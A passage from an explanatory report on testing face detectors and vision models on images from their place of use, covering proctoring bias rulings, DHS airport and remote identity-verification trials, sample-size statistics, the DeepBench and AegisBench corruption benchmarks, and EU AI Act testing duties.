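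The university replied that the student's log-in times were not exceptional and that a bad internet connection might have been to blame. NL Times (2022) reports that the institute gave the university ten weeks to supply verifiable data. In its final ruling in October 2023, the institute found no discrimination in this individual case, according to VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023). According to the ruling, as quoted by Times Higher Education, she had no more problems than other students, and her skin colour had not caused the ones she had. The institute also said the university should have handled her complaint better.

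The ruling covers one student's case, so it doesn't establish how well the detector works on dark skin in general. Proctorio commissioned an audit that reportedly found no difference by skin tone, but experts disputed it in a report by the Dutch broadcaster RTL Nieuws that PrivacyWeb republished. Without records for the other students, it is very hard to tell whether a failed detection was due to a biased detector or a bad connection. A university could collect better evidence by recording every failed detection, along with the lighting and, if the student agrees to give it, their skin tone.

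*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* examined which students the software flagged for possible cheating, a step that comes after face detection. It found that the software flagged students with darker skin more often, especially women with the darkest skin. A flag could result from losing track of a face or from how the software judges movement or gaze, so the study doesn't measure how often the software missed faces.

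### Airport checks and passport photographs

The clearest evidence of a detector failing in a real system comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests its agencies' face systems on volunteers. Two of the systems tested belonged to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. Nextgov's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that the one used at ordinary checkpoints succeeded more than 99% of the time both at capturing a face and at matching it to an identity document. The other, a trial of identification without documents, also matched faces more than 99% of the time but captured them only 93% of the time, because of errors in the program that checks whether a photograph contains a face.

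Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* reports that the detector's success rate ranged from 88% to 97% and varied with skin tone, race, gender and age. If those are the rates for the worst and best groups, the detector failed four times as often on one as on the other. A test of the matching program alone would have shown a nearly perfect system. The TSA added a step in which staff take the photograph manually, so the failures did not stop travellers but delayed them by two or three seconds each.

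These tests are much closer to real use than a benchmark is, but they can miss small differences between groups. Biometric Update quotes the DHS as saying that its tests of some border systems could reliably detect only differences of five percentage points or more. A finding of "no difference" could therefore occur even if one group failed 1% of the time and another 4%.

Passport-photo checks mostly involve steps after detection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests programs that check whether a person's eyes are open, whether the mouth is open and whether anything covers the face. A program that wrongly reports closed eyes has already found the face, so a better detector would not help. Police face searches are a matching task. For NPL (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a search program that lists the stored faces that best match a photograph.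 Its results shouldn't be quoted as evidence about detection.

### Identity verification on people's own phones

Banks and government websites often ask a user to photograph an identity card and then take a selfie. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products for the US General Services Administration in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*. The 3,991 participants used their own phones in their own surroundings. Four of the products wrongly rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%.

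A rejection could come from the image capture, the document check, the comparison of the two faces or the check that the selfie shows a live person. The published results don't separate these, so they don't show how often face detection caused a rejection. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* lists this as a question for later analysis, along with whether newer or more expensive phones do better.

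The true burden on users may be higher, because Fatima and colleagues left out people who abandoned the process for technical or personal reasons. Their test of fairness is also lenient. They call a product equitable if every group's rejection rate falls within a band around the average. For the best product that band ran from 6% to 15%, so it could have passed while rejecting one group twice as often as another.

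A DHS test in 2025 separated some of the steps. It used 1,632 volunteers and three phone models at a test centre in Maryland, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. The 16 systems had no difficulty taking and processing the selfie. Some failed earlier, when finding and cropping the small face printed on the identity card, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports. That is at least partly a detection failure, on a kind of image WIDER FACE was not designed to cover. Three systems also rejected more than half of genuine users at the matching stage, which a researcher at the test centre thought might be due to configuration or image processing.

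Small failure rates add up across steps. If a product has three steps that each accept 97% of genuine users, it accepts 91% overall, assuming the failures are independent. In an earlier round of DHS tests, only 5% of more than 3,000 combinations of components verified at least 90% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans*. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that error rates also varied significantly between phone models.

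The weakest step is often one that does not involve the face. In 2025 the DHS also tested seven programs that check whether an identity document is genuine. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one program met the security target, another met the usability target, and none was robust. A bank that chose a better face detector for a product that includes such a check would probably see little change in its overall error rate.

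### Whether rankings carry over

Researchers can fairly reply that they build benchmarks to rank models, not to forecast errors in the field. A ranking can be right even when the scores don't match performance in use. This is a good defence if the model that does better on the benchmark also does better in use.

ImageNet rankings sometimes hold on other images. The order of models hardly changed on ImageNetV2, and ImageNet accuracy ranked models well on the Dollar Street photographs. Fang and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In tests of distribution shift, the categories usually stay the same and nobody retrains the model, so gains on the old images tend to carry over to the new ones. In their own study, the categories changed and every model was trained further, so the models' other differences could affect the results more. A buyer who wants a ready-made model for everyday objects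 can therefore put more trust in an ImageNet ranking than a buyer who will train a model on X-rays or insects.

The ecology results are a serious problem for the defence, because anyone who used the ranking to choose between two good models would pick the worse one about a third of the time, which is too often for the ranking to settle the choice. But a wrong pick often does little damage. EfficientNet B4, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 19 models, was five points below the best of them on camera-trap pictures but less than one point below the best on each of the other five collections. Among the models Stevens lists by family, SigLIP 2 did best both on ImageNet and on average over BioBench's nine ecology tasks. It was a poor choice only for particular tasks, such as identifying fungi.

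A ranking from related practical tasks works better than one from ImageNet. When Fang and colleagues predicted each model's accuracy on one of six practical collections, adding its average on the other five to its ImageNet accuracy improved the prediction for every collection except the satellite images, where the models hardly differed. Someone choosing a model for a new kind of microscope would do well to look first for results on other microscope images, even if fewer models have published scores on them.

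There is little evidence on whether face detectors rank the same in use as they do on benchmarks. The GSA study and the 2025 DHS test of selfie matching published their results under aliases, so outsiders mostly can't compare the products' rankings with those of their detectors on WIDER FACE. The closest evidence that rankings change is the test by Dooley and colleagues, in which MogFace led on cropped portraits but trailed all three commercial services on whole scenes.

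Organisations also have to make decisions that rankings don't cover, such as how many staff to put at a gate. The TSA needed a manual photograph step because its detector failed on about 7 in 100 passengers, and would have needed one even if every rival detector had been worse.

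## Testing on images from the place of use

An organisation that wants to know how often a face detector will miss people at a particular door has to test it on pictures from that door. A deployment sample is a set of test images from the cameras, places and people that a system will be used with. Most of the rules for collecting one are meant to keep the detector and its vendor from influencing the result.

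In an invented example, an office complex has 5,000 pass holders and about 4,000 entries a day. A camera at the gate films each person who steps up, a detector finds the face, and another program compares it with the person's registered photograph. If the detector finds no face within two seconds, a receptionist checks the pass by hand.

### Setting conditions and limits in advance

The tester starts by writing down everything that varies at the gate, including the light, the weather, what people wear and how tall they are. Here the glass doors face east, so on winter mornings the sun shines into the camera from behind people's heads. Wheelchair users' faces appear near the bottom of the picture. The tester learns these things by visiting the site and asking the reception staff. A public collection is unlikely to include them.

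The acceptable error rate should depend on what happens after a failure. If reception can handle 40 manual checks a day, the detector may fail on 1% of the 4,000 daily entries. The tester also sets a limit for each condition, say 3%, because the average can be good even when the detector does very badly for one hour. False detections need a separate limit and should be measured while the entrance is empty, since a face on a poster could trigger the comparison program all night.

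The definition of a failure should match what users experience. At this gate, an entry fails if the detector never draws a box with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the person's face during the two seconds. An entry succeeds even if the detector misses the face in three frames and finds it in the fourth.

The tester fixes the limits and the confidence threshold before seeing any test results, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards to accept a disappointing result. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a pass by luck. A detector whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing a typical test. If a buyer tries five such detectors, each on its own sample, the chance that at least one passes is up to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵).

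### Drawing and labelling the sample

The tester chooses recording times at random within each condition, over enough weeks to include different weather. The detector must not affect which images enter the sample. If the camera saves a clip only when the detector finds a face, the test leaves out everyone the detector misses, so the measured failure rate is zero. A sensor in the gate can start the recording instead. The tester keeps the blurred and half-hidden faces, and saves the images as the detector would receive them.

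The test images have to exclude the images used to choose the threshold and any near copies of them. SARD is a collection of frames from drone video of staged rescues, and its neighbouring frames are almost identical. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore grouped the images by a shared part of the filename and put each group entirely into training, validation or testing. At the gate, the tester can group the images by person, so that nobody appears in both sets.

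Two people then draw the face boxes without seeing the detector's output, and a third settles their disagreements. Starting from the detector's boxes would be quicker, but annotators are easily influenced, as Kisel and colleagues found when they showed theirs GPT-4o's answers. If a picture is too dark for the annotators to see a person, the gate's record still shows that somebody came through, so the detector's failure to find a face still counts as a miss.

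### How many images the test needs

Suppose the detector's true failure rate is p and the test has n independent images. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

A test on 300 independent images with no failures supports a failure rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 such images, also with no failures.

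A small test that allows no failures often rejects good detectors. The table shows three tests, each of which would pass a detector with a 1% failure rate no more than 5% of the time.

| Independent images | Failures allowed | Chance that a detector with a 0.5% failure rate passes | Chance that one with a 0.2% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | 95% |
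| 3,000 | 20 | 92% | Over 99% |

With 300 images, the buyer would have about a four-in-five chance of rejecting a detector twice as good as required. The larger tests cost more to label but make the buyer much less likely to reject a suitable product.

All of these figures assume independent images, which video does not provide. Suppose the tester films 300 people, takes ten frames of each, and scores the 3,000 frames separately. If the results for frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the frames are worth only

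3,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 3,000 / 5.5 ≈ 545

independent images. A perfect result then supports a failure rate below about 0.55%, not 0.1%. A test without failures also gives the tester no way to estimate the correlation, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count people instead of frames, which leaves 300 and a limit of 1%.

A small office may not have 300 people. If it has 80 pass holders, the tester can invite all of them, and the result then covers everyone who will use the door, but only for the days and conditions of the test.

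### Reading the result

Suppose the tester at the office complex samples 750 entries in each of four conditions, with a different person each time. Sampling the rare conditions as heavily as the common ones gives a usable failure rate for each.

| Condition | Share of all entries | Failures in 750 entries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight | 60% | 3 | 0.4% |
| Low sun behind the person | 10% | 30 | 4.0% |
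| Dark outside, lamps on | 20% | 6 | 0.8% |
| Rain, with hoods and umbrellas | 10% | 9 | 1.2% |

The 48 failures are 1.6% of the sample, but that figure treats low sun as if it were as common as ordinary daylight, much as mCE treats all corruptions as equally common. Multiplying each failure rate by its share of entries gives

0.6 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4.0% + 0.2 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 1.2% = 0.92%.

This is under the 1% limit, but the 95% upper bound on the estimate is about 1.2%, so the test has not shown that the detector meets the requirement. The failure rate in low sun is also above the 3% limit for a single condition. If 1,500 people arrive between eight and nine on a sunny winter morning, reception would have about 60 failures in an hour, more than it can handle in a day.

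The building manager may be able to fix the problem without changing the detector, for example by fitting a blind. If a new sample of 750 low-sun entries taken with the blind in place has only three failures, the overall estimate falls to 0.56%, with an upper limit of about 0.8%, and the system passes. The sample has to be new because the vendor or the manager may have used the old images to find the fix.

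There are probably too few wheelchair users to estimate their failure rate reliably, but the tester can still ask several to try the gate. If the detector misses most of them, that is enough to show that the camera is too high or its view is too narrow.

### Sampling after release

Conditions and commercial services can both change after installation, so the operator should keep drawing random entries and labelling them in the same way. With 100 entries a week and a failure rate of 1%, three or more failures occur by chance in about 8% of weeks, so one such week is only weak evidence that the rate has risen. Twelve or more failures in four weeks would occur by chance in only about one in 1,000 four-week periods, and would be a good reason to investigate. The operator should also run a new test straight away after a software update or a change of camera or lamps.

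The detector's log can't replace this sampling, because a missed face leaves no entry in it. A person who can't get through a gate will complain, but software that only counts visitors or blurs faces can miss people for months without anyone noticing.

### When public benchmarks still help

Photographing thousands of entries for every product on the market would be wasteful. A buyer can run ten candidates on the easier tiers of WIDER FACE, drop the clearly weaker ones, and test the remaining two or three at the gate. A difference of a point or two shouldn't be a reason to drop a product, because close rankings often change with the images.

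Public collections and artificial perturbations are also useful for testing conditions that are too rare or dangerous to photograph on site, such as smoke in a lobby. However, generic corruptions may be a poor match for the place of use, and two recent projects try to tailor them to the setting.

### DeepBench and corruptions chosen from a description

DeepBench uses a language model to choose image corruptions that suit a particular use. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a short description of a domain and a fixed list of 16 corruptions, such as noise, shadow, rain and rotation. They repeated the request ten times for each of six domains and kept the corruptions chosen in more than half of the answers. DeepBench then applies these at several strengths.

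DeepBench doesn't require labelled images. For each image, it can report the share of altered copies that the model labels differently from the original. If the images come with correct labels, it also reports accuracy.

GPT-4o's choices were stable and mostly sensible. It chose changes in brightness and contrast for nearly every domain, and clouds for satellite pictures. It never chose a change that Koddenbrock and colleagues had listed as implausible for a domain, such as rain in medical images, but this check rules out only obvious mistakes. The researchers did not compare the chosen changes or their strengths with photographs from the places described.

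Another weakness is that the request was for "augmentation recommendations", which normally means ways of varying training images. GPT-4o justified mirroring faces on the grounds that it makes the data more diverse. That is a reason to mirror training images, but mirrored test images would not represent what most entrance cameras capture.

The researchers tested three models that match images with text: CLIP, SigLIP and ALIGN. CLIP had the lowest corruption error in all six domains. On small pictures of faces labelled by emotion, ALIGN scored 65% on clean images and CLIP 60%, but mild noise reduced ALIGN's accuracy almost to chance. A buyer choosing between these two on clean accuracy alone would have picked ALIGN, the wrong model for a noisy camera.

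The label-free score is less helpful for comparing models. Within each model and domain, accuracy fell as the model's labels changed more often, with correlations between −0.79 and −1.00. But on the driving images, SigLIP and ALIGN changed their labels less often than CLIP and still had higher corruption errors. An operator can use the score to find the conditions in which a model is less accurate, but needs labelled images to choose between models.

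The results also depend on small details of the model. Two versions of the same CLIP network scored 78% and 62% on clean pictures of factory items, although they are listed as differing in just one mathematical function.

For the office entrance, a tool like this could provide a quick checklist before anyone visits the site. It covers labelling but not face detection, and it can only draw on a fixed list, which has no entry for a wheelchair user's face at the edge of the frame.

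### AegisBench and modelled disaster conditions

AegisBench, from November 2026, bases its corruptions on the physical conditions of searching for missing people by drone. The nine corruptions represent floods, wildfires, storms and the dust after an earthquake, each at three severities. For eight of them, Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked on 20 images that a measured property, such as average brightness or contrast, changed steadily from one severity to the next. ImageNet-C's elastic transformation would have failed such a check.

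On clean images, the three detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. In the lowest light, they found none of the 337 people in one collection or the 1,097 in the other. Resampling the images gives an interval of 0 to 0 for recall, because every resample contains only misses. The 3/n rule, which treats the people as independent, gives a more realistic upper limit on recall of about 0.9% for the first collection and 0.3% for the second.

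At the mildest low-light setting, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people in one collection, while RT-DETR found nobody in the same images, so at least some of the people were still detectable. In the other collection, glare on water raised Faster R-CNN's false detections from 33 to 655, an increase that recall alone would not show.

The comparison with real darkness is the most useful part of the study. One of the detectors found only 2 of the 759 people in 300 night photographs taken by drones, which fits the result with artificial darkness. But the photographs show lit city streets, while the detector was trained on pictures of people in open country. Vinaykumar and Kamasani concede that they would need daytime pictures of the same kind of scene to separate the effect of darkness from that of the new setting.

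The researchers then gave each detector more training on mildly darkened images. In the strongest artificial low light, the share of people found rose from zero to between 6% and 19%. On the real night photographs, the one detector they tested found 4 people instead of 2. A vendor could have presented the first result as a solution to night searches, but the second suggests that the extra training would have been nearly useless in the field.

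AegisBench applies one corruption at a time, although a flood at night combines several, and its severities are not based on measurements from real disasters. Its results can't be used to estimate what share of people a drone will miss in a given fire, but they give an agency good reason not to rely on these detectors in the dark. The researchers suggest measuring the light during the flight so the operator knows when to stop trusting the software.

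### What EU law and draft standards require

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, sets detailed testing duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text on data. It requires test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible, and to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system will work. A public benchmark alone would rarely meet these requirements, and the obvious way to meet them is to test on a sample of images from the place of use.

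Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes recording the system's error rates and limits and reporting on robustness tests under difficult conditions. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) examine the difficulties of applying the article, partly to inform the benchmarks and measurement methods it provides for.

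These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometrics, recruitment and education. For AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028. One reason given in the regulation is that technical standards were late, but the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly after it, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

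Probably none of these duties would apply to the office entrance. In its examples for biometrics, the European Commission does not count a system as high-risk if it confirms people's identity only to let them into a building, but it does count software that identifies a suspected burglar from a security camera. If the complex also used its gate camera to identify suspected burglars, the face detector might count as part of the high-risk system because, according to Hogan Lovells, the Commission may assess components that work together as a whole.

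The biometrics category depends much more on whether a system identifies or categorises people than on how serious a missed detection would be. The Commission's examples leave out drone systems that only check whether a missing person is present, though missing someone could lead to a death. Operators may therefore have as much reason to test these systems as those classed as high-risk.

Neither article gives a sample size, a maximum error rate or a list of corruptions to test. That is understandable in a law that covers products as varied as lifts and exam software, but a provider could claim that a few hundred easily obtained photographs are representative, and the text alone would not be enough to decide whether they are.

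The draft standards may not set an error limit for entrance cameras either. The draft for computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defines measures such as average precision (AP) and IoU. Its scope section states that these measures describe performance at one point in time and do not guarantee stable performance in every setting. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence* gives March 2027 as the planned publication date. A separate draft, prEN 18229-2, covers robustness. Its comment period closed in January 2026, according to a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS (2025). The listing describes the draft's requirements as high-level, so the draft seems unlikely to set such a limit.

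The 2026 regulation removes one obstacle to testing for differences between groups. Organisations may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct harmful bias even in systems that are not high-risk. They may do so only where it is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough, and they must delete the data afterwards. The regulation does not require such testing for systems outside the high-risk class.

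### What a test report should contain

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the technical documentation must record, including the system's version, the main characteristics of the test data, accuracy for specific groups, and dated and signed test reports. Vinaykumar and Kamasani also recommend reporting results separately for each condition, at the threshold the system will use. The table combines these requirements with the procedure above.

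| Fact to report | Entry for the office entrance |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the detector and camera software, image size, lens, confidence threshold |
| Purpose and definition of failure | Finding the face of a person at the gate; no box with an IoU of at least 0.5 within two seconds |
| Limits, and the date they were set | 1% of all entries, 3% in any condition, a maximum number of false detections per hour |
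| Sample | Dates, method of drawing, number of entries and of different people, images left out and why |
| Labels | Who drew the boxes, whether they saw the detector's output, how often they disagreed |
| Results by condition | Number of entries and failures in each, the weighted total and its upper limit |
| Results by group | The same figures by age, gender and skin tone, with a row for people without a label |
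| False detections | Number per hour, and hours of empty footage tested |
| Artificial tests | Software, severity, and length of any blur relative to the height of the face |
| Conditions not tested | Snow, smoke, emergency lighting |
| Decision | Who made it and when, what had to change first, and which events require a new test |
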